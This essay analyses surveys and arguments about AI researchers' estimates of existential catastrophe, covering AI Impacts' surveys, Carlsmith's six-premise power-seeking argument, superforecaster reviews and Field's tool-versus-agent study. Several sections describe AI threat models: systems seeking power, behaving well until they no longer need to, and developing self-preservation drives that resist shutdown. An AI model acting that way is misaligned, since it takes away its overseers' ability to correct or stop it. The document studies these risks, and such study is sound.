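AI Impacts has asked about the worst outcomes in four ways. Three of its questions share the outcome "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in other words an existential catastrophe:

- The general question is about "future AI advances" causing this outcome, and has no end date.
- The loss-of-control question gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
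- The 100-year question, new in 2023, is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

Each person got only one of these questions, chosen at random. Everyone also got a broader question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

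| Question | 2022 | 2023 | Share giving at least 10% in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321) | 47% |
| Loss of control | median 10%, mean 20.5% (162) | median 10%, mean 19.4% (661) | 51% |
| Within 100 years | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% (655) | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" result of HLMI | median 5%, mean 14% (559) | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704) | 38% |

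The loss-of-control question has the highest median, which is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. Neither median moved between 2022 and 2023, but comparing the general question's 5% for 2022 with the loss-of-control question's 10% for 2023 would make the typical estimate appear to double in a year.

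The broader question produced the lowest estimates, even though respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, which should if anything raise them. Perhaps respondents assign less probability to extinction when they have to divide the total between it and four other outcomes. Adding a limit of 100 years made little difference, which suggests that most respondents who see a danger expect it within a century.

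About two thirds of the people who gave these answers thought good outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. *ai impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in ai*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the mean probabilities for all five outcomes: 23% for extremely good, 29% for on balance good, 21% for neutral, 18% for on balance bad and 9% for extremely bad. Respondents also rated how much concern various harms deserved, and they rated false information highest, well above a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

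Surveys up to the autumn of 2023 don't show AI researchers becoming steadily more afraid. In the year before the Bletchley summit, ChatGPT was released and many people signed two letters warning about AI's dangers, yet the medians on the general and loss-of-control questions didn't change. On the general question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The median on that question was also 5% in 2016, and a separate 2019 survey of researchers who had published at the same two conferences found a median of 2%.

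### How much the estimates rose in 2024

Portfolio reports that answers to the general question in December 2024 had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, while the mean had risen only about two percentage points, from 16.2%.

The median rose so much more because people answer in round numbers. Many say 5% or 10%, and few say 7%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general question gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%. If three or four people in every hundred move from 5% to 10%, that is enough to bring the share above half and raise the median to 10%.

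Portfolio also reports combined results for the three direct questions. The 1,489 answers have a mean of 18.2%, with 51% of researchers answering 10% or more and 26% answering 25% or more. Combining the three 2023 questions, weighted by the number of answers, gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% of researchers answering 10% or more. If AI Impacts divided people among the questions in roughly the same proportions both times, the mean rose by about 1.6 points, and the share who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe rose by about four points.

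With samples of this size, chance could easily move the mean by a point or the share by two, so the rise is probably real among the people who answered. But it is small enough that a modest change in who chose to answer could explain it. The surveys support the claim that researchers became slightly more worried in the year after Bletchley, but not that they became twice as worried.

### The spread did not shrink

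Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in December 2024, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues report the width of the interquartile range but not its endpoints. On the general question, the median was 5% and the range was 19 points wide, so the lower end must be between 0% and 5% and the upper end between 19% and 24%. Since people tend to give round numbers, the ends were almost certainly 1% and 20%.

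The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles went from about 1%, 5% and 20% to 1%, 10% and 25%. The interquartile range grew from 19 points to 24. In odds, the upper quartile went from about 25 times the lower one to 33 times. The median and upper quartile rose while the lower quartile stayed the same, which is the opposite of what the second test of narrowing requires. The interquartile range had been the same in 2022 and 2023, at 19 points on the general question and 29 on the loss-of-control question.

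However, Hanania doesn't say whether his chart shows the general question alone or all three direct questions together, and Portfolio's combined shares fit his quartiles well. If the chart combines them, it should be compared with the combined answers for 2023, whose upper quartile must have been between about 20% and 30%. In that case the spread may have grown a little, stayed the same or shrunk somewhat, none of which would mean that researchers had reached agreement.

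In 2024, about three quarters of researchers put the chance of catastrophe below 25%, so most of them reject the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. About half put it at 10% or more, which is far from LeCun's lack of concern. Researchers disagree widely between these extremes, but Hanania goes too far when he concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

Researchers may not realise how widely they disagree. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much". More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public, as Grace and colleagues suggest, but many other AI researchers share those concerns.

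The first test of narrowing is whether the medians of different groups approach each other, and a rise in one group's median can bring it closer to some estimates and further from others. The median researcher has moved towards people such as Hinton, who gave 10–20% in 2024, but away from anyone who started lower and stayed there. In a 2022 study, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. If they had kept to that figure, the median AI researcher's odds would have gone from about 14 times theirs to about 29 times. Part of that gap comes from the questions, because the one put to researchers includes permanent disempowerment and has no end date.

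### Researchers expect human-level machines much sooner

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has changed far more than the estimated risk. To calculate the date, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within 20. It fits a curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. It asks respondents to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption, and to consider what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

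Other respondents answer a similar question about jobs. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automatable when every occupation is.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
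| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the 2022 date as 2059, and small corrections to the data and code later changed it to 2060. Either way, the date had barely moved in six years. It then moved earlier by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023, and by another five years in the 14 months after that.

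In 2016, researchers thought there was an even chance of HLMI within 45 years, and by the end of 2024 they thought there was an even chance within 18 years. Eight years had passed in between, so the date they gave for an even chance had moved 19 years earlier.

The much later dates for jobs are hard to explain, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people ought to be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap, though the two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions. The gap has almost halved since 2022, but the date is still 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs. Both are official answers, so it is misleading to quote only 2042 as the date by which researchers expect machines to match people at everything.

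Some groups of researchers also disagree persistently about when HLMI will arrive. In 2023, those who took their first degree in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. In 2016 and 2022, they also expected it significantly sooner than those educated in North America.

Researchers' estimates of the risk have not risen in step with their expectations of earlier powerful AI. The largest change in expected dates, between 2022 and 2023, came with no rise in the estimated risk, and the smaller change that followed came with a slight rise. One reason may be that the general question about risk has no end date, so a person can expect HLMI a decade sooner without changing their estimate of the chance that it ends badly.

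Researchers also didn't change their view of how quickly AI would improve after HLMI arrives. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. This matters for the risk because a slower transition would give people more time to notice and correct problems.

### What has happened since December 2024

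The answers given in 2024 were not published until September 2026, during a public argument about extinction. In October 2025 Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents therefore answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon. They also answered before Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026 and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts.

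They also hadn't foreseen how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as Navier–Stokes. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts also gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's prize problems by 2040. If OpenAI's proof is correct, many researchers have good reason to expect other milestones sooner than they had forecast.

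It is much less clear whether researchers have also raised their estimates of catastrophe. The July attack could alarm some and reassure others. In the year of ChatGPT, their forecast dates changed dramatically, but their estimates of extinction hardly moved. The alarm of September 2026 also came largely from people at the frontier labs, whom AI Impacts probably undercounts, and the December 2024 survey is too early to show whether the wider field shares that alarm.

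A newer poll is small and uses different questions. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. With so few respondents, each share could be off by up to about ten points even if the sample were random.

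These answers can't be compared with the 10% from 2024, because calling a risk plausible doesn't give it a probability, and a major risk to humanity may fall short of extinction. In the same poll, about 10% of researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That figure is a share of researchers, so it isn't directly comparable to the 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023, which was the average probability of an extremely bad outcome.

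The poll's answers about timing have a similar problem. Two thirds of respondents thought that AGI already exists or will within five years, but Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than any human worker, so a researcher could think that AGI is already here and still expect HLMI in 2042.

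## How much do the answers depend on the wording and on who is asked?

In December 2024, 51% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% or more. A few months earlier, a team at University College London had asked thousands of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk. Both results could be accurate even if the two groups held exactly the same views, because the first question was about how likely a catastrophe is and the second was about what worried researchers most.

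### Asking researchers for their biggest worry

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had posted papers in four AI-related fields on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and three quarters said their job mostly involved AI.

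The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, with 3.4%.

That low rank depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although AI Impacts' questions cover all three. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, they would total 8.4% and rank fourth. The team's main coder acknowledges in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. But merging categories would move other worries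 up the ranking too. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these researchers were more worried about what people do with AI than about AI taking over.

### Why both results can be true

A researcher may see a 10% chance that AI ends badly for humanity and still worry most about fake videos, because those are already widespread. Similarly, someone who lives on a fault line may see a 10% chance of a devastating earthquake and still name rent as their biggest worry, because it is due every month.

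AI Impacts' own data show that researchers do combine these views. In December 2024 it also asked them how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to Portfolio, 83% of researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% expressed that level of concern about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian regimes controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figures were much lower for the two scenarios closest to a takeover, at 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for AI that causes a catastrophe.

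So researchers who give substantial odds of catastrophe, as a group, still rank it well below misinformation. They could also rate as many scenarios highly as they liked. In 2023, AI Impacts found that each of its eleven scenarios drew substantial or extreme concern from at least a third of respondents. When people are asked for "one thing", they have to choose, and a danger that everybody ranks sixth or seventh will hardly appear in the results.

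Still, someone who firmly believed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of ending human control of the future would probably mention it first. Few researchers do, which suggests that many hold their estimates loosely or think of the danger as distant. O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is too strong, because a ranking of worries doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. About half of the same respondents also agreed that AGI is inevitable.

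### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys, and the replies

O'Donovan and colleagues wanted an open question partly because they distrust AI Impacts' approach of treating researchers as experts who can forecast and asking them for the probability of a disaster. Other researchers have made more specific complaints, and Katja Grace answered many of them in AI Impacts' FAQ, some much better than others.

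Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). He also objected that some questions required people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, so almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

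His complaint about HLMI applies to only one of the questions about the worst outcomes. That question required respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, and it produced the lowest estimates in 2023. Anyone who thought AI would never be dangerous could answer 0% to the others.

He has a better case on the general framing. Grace replies that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, and that several wordings of the question got similar answers. This shows that small changes in wording matter little, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody brings up extinction, because every version does. O'Donovan and colleagues came close to testing that with their blank space, and extinction nearly disappeared from the answers. But nobody can find out how likely researchers think extinction is without mentioning it.

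Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey never specified how AI would cause human extinction. Grace concedes that it isn't clear what respondents had in mind. Some wrote about outcomes other than extinction, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate the survey's findings.

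The low response rate, about 15% in 2023, is a more familiar problem. If worried people are keener to reply, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. In response, Grace points to the vague invitation and to the 95% of those who answered at least one question who reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure.

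This reply refutes the claim that the median is an artefact of who took part. It doesn't rule out a smaller bias, since others besides Dietterich presumably declined because of their opinions. If researchers who put the risk below 10% were only half as likely as the rest to answer the 2024 survey, the true share giving 10% or more would be about 34% instead of 51%. For the true share to be 3%, the more worried researchers would have to be about 30 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which isn't plausible.

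This objection applies more strongly to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues than to the one by AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't pay respondents, and their stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The responses they analysed come from about 4% of the people they invited, which is the figure Grace uses.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts' list of venues leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Grace's defence of the response rate doesn't address this objection, because researchers who publish only at those conferences would be missing even if everyone invited had responded. The surveys can describe people who publish technical AI research, but not everyone who studies what AI does to society.

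Another objection is that people who aren't used to thinking in probabilities may type 5% when they only mean "very unlikely". Grace cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of almost a million when people were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". She replies that somebody who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, and that she knows of only one study that has found the effect. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers.

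The point about rounding is good if people have a tiny number in mind and type a larger one. It is less convincing if they have no number in mind, since they may type 5% just as a polite way to say "probably not". People who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which supports Grace's argument about non-response but weakens her argument here. The researchers who had thought about it most may also have done so because they were already worried. These are reasons not to make much of the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10%, but they don't show that the true risk is tiny or that researchers think it is.

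Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before they answer, and nobody has shown that AI researchers are good at forecasting events like these. Grace largely agrees. She calls the predictions inconsistent and unreliable, and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She gives two good reasons to run the surveys anyway, though neither is a reason to trust the number. The first is that people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. The second is that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down.

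Finally, some critics point to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on the existential risk of AI. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it is spent on paying respondents to reduce bias. The funding is a fair reason to check the methods closely, but it is not itself a flaw in them.

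### Asking different people

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), journalists say they privately ask almost every AI leader which AI risk worries them most, which is nearly the same open question that O'Donovan and colleagues put to researchers. They report that almost all the leaders name a killer pathogen, while the most common category of answer among the researchers reached only 10.6%. Axios gives no count, and people who run AI companies talk to one another a great deal, but the difference is too large to be explained by wording.

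Who is asked affects probabilities just as clearly. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question resembles the one AI Impacts asked, but its deadline is earlier than in any version of that question, which should lower the answers if anything. But people who think the risk is negligible rarely work on preventing it, and organisers rarely invite them to such a meeting. Nobody in this group answered less than 5%, while a quarter of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed answered 1% or less.

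Even these 59 people disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers falling between 14% and 50%. Some also read the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, including policy advisers, governance specialists and AI researchers, and their answers at first seem even more alarming. In late 2025 they estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against it. For 18 of the risks, the average probability they gave for a catastrophe was at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic precautions, the average was still above 10% for five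 risks, including environmental harm, unemployment, weapons and cyberattacks.

The results are much less alarming given how low the study set the bar for a catastrophe. Financial losses of more than $100 billion were enough, and Hurricane Katrina alone did that much damage. The study warns that experts may have focused on the kind of harm that was easiest to quantify. It also warns that the levels set for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, since a permanent authoritarian regime would be much worse than a $100 billion loss. Small changes to the definitions, it says, could move individual risks above or below 10%. The panel may be more worried than typical AI researchers, but the study can't show this because the outcome and the deadline also differ.

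Two press polls from autumn 2026 provide limited evidence. Playtech reports that 37.9% of the 103 researchers in Cybernews' October poll named human misuse as the biggest risk of the next ten years and 20.4% named misalignment. Both figures are rough because the sample was small. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an existential catastrophe before 2050. Answers ranged from "low" to 60–80% among three mathematics professors, and others declined to give an estimate, so the poll can't establish a typical view.

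These figures are weak evidence of a trend. The medians rise from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024 and 25% in February 2026, but the last figure comes from people who work on preventing the catastrophe, and many of them would probably have given a high number in 2023 as well.

| Study | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors at six leading AI venues | Probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment | 51% gave at least 10% |
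| AI Impacts, December 2024 | The same survey | How much concern each scenario deserves over 30 years | Substantial or extreme: 83% for false information, 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 10.6% malicious use, 3.4% existential risk |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 experts from 37 countries | Probability by 2030 of more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks |
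| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Biggest risk of the next ten years | 37.9% misuse, 20.4% misalignment |
| Svenska Dagbladet, November 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | Risk of extinction or similar loss of control before 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some gave no estimate |

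## Which beliefs separate the worried from the unworried?

Two people can end up very far apart on the chance of catastrophe without disagreeing much about any single step towards it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the clearest example. Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, split the case for an AI takeover by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

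1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
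4. Some of the systems people use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Someone who gives every premise 90% gets 53%, and someone who gives every premise 50% gets under 2%. Neither is certain of any premise, yet the first thinks catastrophe is more likely than not and the second thinks it very unlikely.

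This helps explain the spread among AI researchers. The lower and upper quartiles in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were 1% and 25%. In an argument with six steps, averaging about 46% a step gives the lower figure, and averaging about 79% gives the higher one. Carlsmith's own total is just as sensitive. When he put in low and high values that he found plausible, it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Adding 6 to 12 percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises would be enough to produce that increase.

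### Is it fair to multiply the premises?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low number the "multiple stage fallacy". He objects partly because people rarely give any premise more than about 90%, so anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into more premises. Twelve premises at 90% each give only 28%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this with a three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%), which also comes to about 5%. He admits this isn't much of a check, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to make the two versions agree.

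A more serious problem is that people struggle to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had come true. Suppose I think two pictures of the world are equally likely, one in which every premise has a 90% chance and one in which each has a 50% chance. My average for each premise is 70%, and six of those multiply to 12%. But the correct total is the average of the totals for the two pictures, 53% and 1.6%, which is about 27%. I shouldn't use 70% for every premise, because each one that comes true is evidence for the 90% picture. By the sixth, my estimate should be about 88%.

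Catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. A company might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound, though he would raise it by only a percentage point or two. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a stronger objection, that the framing itself lowers estimates. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for humanity to lose, rather than what has to go right for it to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this objection to a concern of Nate Soares, who thinks many separate routes lead to disaster.

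But TFD, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that counting routes to disaster can mislead just as badly in the other direction. Six independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 47% chance of disaster. If the chance of each is really 2%, the total is 11%. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation and instead say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, so the overestimate goes unnoticed.

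I think the multiplication still has some value, because some outcomes need several things to happen, and a person who guesses the total directly can hide that from himself. The objections are good reasons to distrust the 5%. The individual premises are more useful than that total because they show where two people disagree.

### Would people contain the damage?

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters go through Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Their combined answers date from May 2023.

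| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the technology. Their first three answers multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. They were far less worried about what would happen once dangerous systems were in use, and the largest gap is over whether trillion-dollar damage would grow into a permanent loss of control. (Their six answers multiply to only 0.2%. The 1% is higher probably in part because the people who worry about one premise tend to worry about the others, which combining the answers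 premise by premise leaves out.)

In this comparison, at least, the low estimates came mostly from confidence that people would stop the damage in time, not from thinking that AI will stay weak or that alignment is easy. Carlsmith shares some of that confidence. He expects people to contain early failures and respond with recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and he notes that the United States cut back on nuclear power after accidents. But he thinks correction could fail if AI improves too quickly, if systems behave well until they no longer need to, or if careful companies fall behind careless ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of early failure he had in mind.

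### Tool or agent?

The worried and the unworried also disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. Field asked how much they agreed with nine statements and found that some of the answers were correlated.

People who said that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to say that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave and that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated. Others expected advanced systems to spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

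This belief matters because switching off an AI ends an accident if the AI is a tool, but an agent may have a reason to prevent the shutdown. The belief is also related to whether people want AGI. Those who thought developers should never build AGI mostly rejected the claim about turning it off, with an average of 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, while those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4. The survey can't show whether thinking AGI is controllable leads people to want it, or the reverse.

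I would be careful about sorting people into two camps, though. In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them (Field also gives the second figure as 78%). Since those shares add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements, even though one belongs to the tool view and the other to the agent view. A person can think that a danger is exaggerated and still think that the people building the technology should worry about it.

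Field's respondents also disagreed about whether existing methods can produce AGI. Only 27% thought they could, and the few safety researchers in the sample were much more likely to think so than the academics. The survey was done before the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Are the unworried just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. Of the experts surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, including 21% who said they knew it well or a fair amount. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it.

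Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (-0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. About 10 of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey, and they naturally know the vocabulary and worry about the risk. If they rated their knowledge of the term two points higher than the other respondents did, they could produce most of the correlation, by my rough calculation.

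Even a stronger correlation wouldn't show which factor causes the other. A researcher who finds the idea of an AI takeover silly has little reason to read about it. Similarly, most people who think astrology is nonsense can't explain its technical terms, and this isn't evidence for astrology. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work, but that argument would be just as weak.

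Many of the experts accepted the idea behind "instrumental convergence" without knowing the term well. About half (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as knew the term well.

Field ran an experiment in which participants read a short passage chosen at random: either one of three warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose a little afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance. I would have expected a larger rise if ignorance were the main obstacle to concern. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people got past this part, roughly 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

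Selection makes these findings harder to interpret. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everybody else, which also counts against the idea that ignorance explains low concern. I suspect unfamiliarity matters for some people but explains little of the disagreement. Selection also affects the worried. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it, and that this probably distorts his own views.

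### How much will AI speed up AI research?

Someone who expects rapid recursive self-improvement has a reason to doubt that society will contain the damage, even if they agree with the superforecasters about everything else.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, researchers also worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or regulate it.

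This doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers agree, because the team found many of its 182 invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. People who study a process are more likely than others to think it important.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles and were more sceptical that automated research would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. The doubters mentioned shortages of computing power and data. In 15 interviews, people distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas for them, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. The failure of AI agents in Kapoor and colleagues' tests fits that distinction so far.

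People who doubted that growth would be explosive could still be worried. Technical reasons for such doubts appear in 16 of the 25 interviews, so at least 11 people must have voiced them and also put automated research among the worst risks. This makes sense if a speed-up could be dangerous without being explosive.

The participants had several explanations for why labs and universities see this so differently. One former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had watched confident objections turn out to be false every couple of years. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in a field with a long record of broken promises, and one said that anyone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that believers tend to leave universities for the labs, and that labs have investors to impress. Only the point about first-hand experience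 gives much reason to think the labs are right, and even that experience could mislead, since people who have watched a few years of rapid progress may be too quick to assume that it will continue.

### Who has to prove what?

Some of the disagreement may be about how much evidence is needed before changing course, rather than about probabilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI was struck that 48% of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, yet the field carried on much as before. He thinks most of them have no confident argument that things will go well, but assume it by default and see no need to change anything until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming.

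Bensinger uses an example from Yudkowsky to explain what is wrong with this. When a company plans a toll bridge, a cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. Both are conservative, but they are guarding against different mistakes. Bensinger thinks AI researchers forecast like the accountant, because modest predictions sound sensible, when they should be designing like the engineer. He also thinks waiting for a clear warning is a mistake, since any sign of danger will be open to argument and nobody wants to be the first to look alarmed.

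On this account, two researchers who both put the risk at 10% can still disagree sharply about who bears the burden of proof. One wants developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, and the other wants critics to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops its development. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of precaution is close to the second position.

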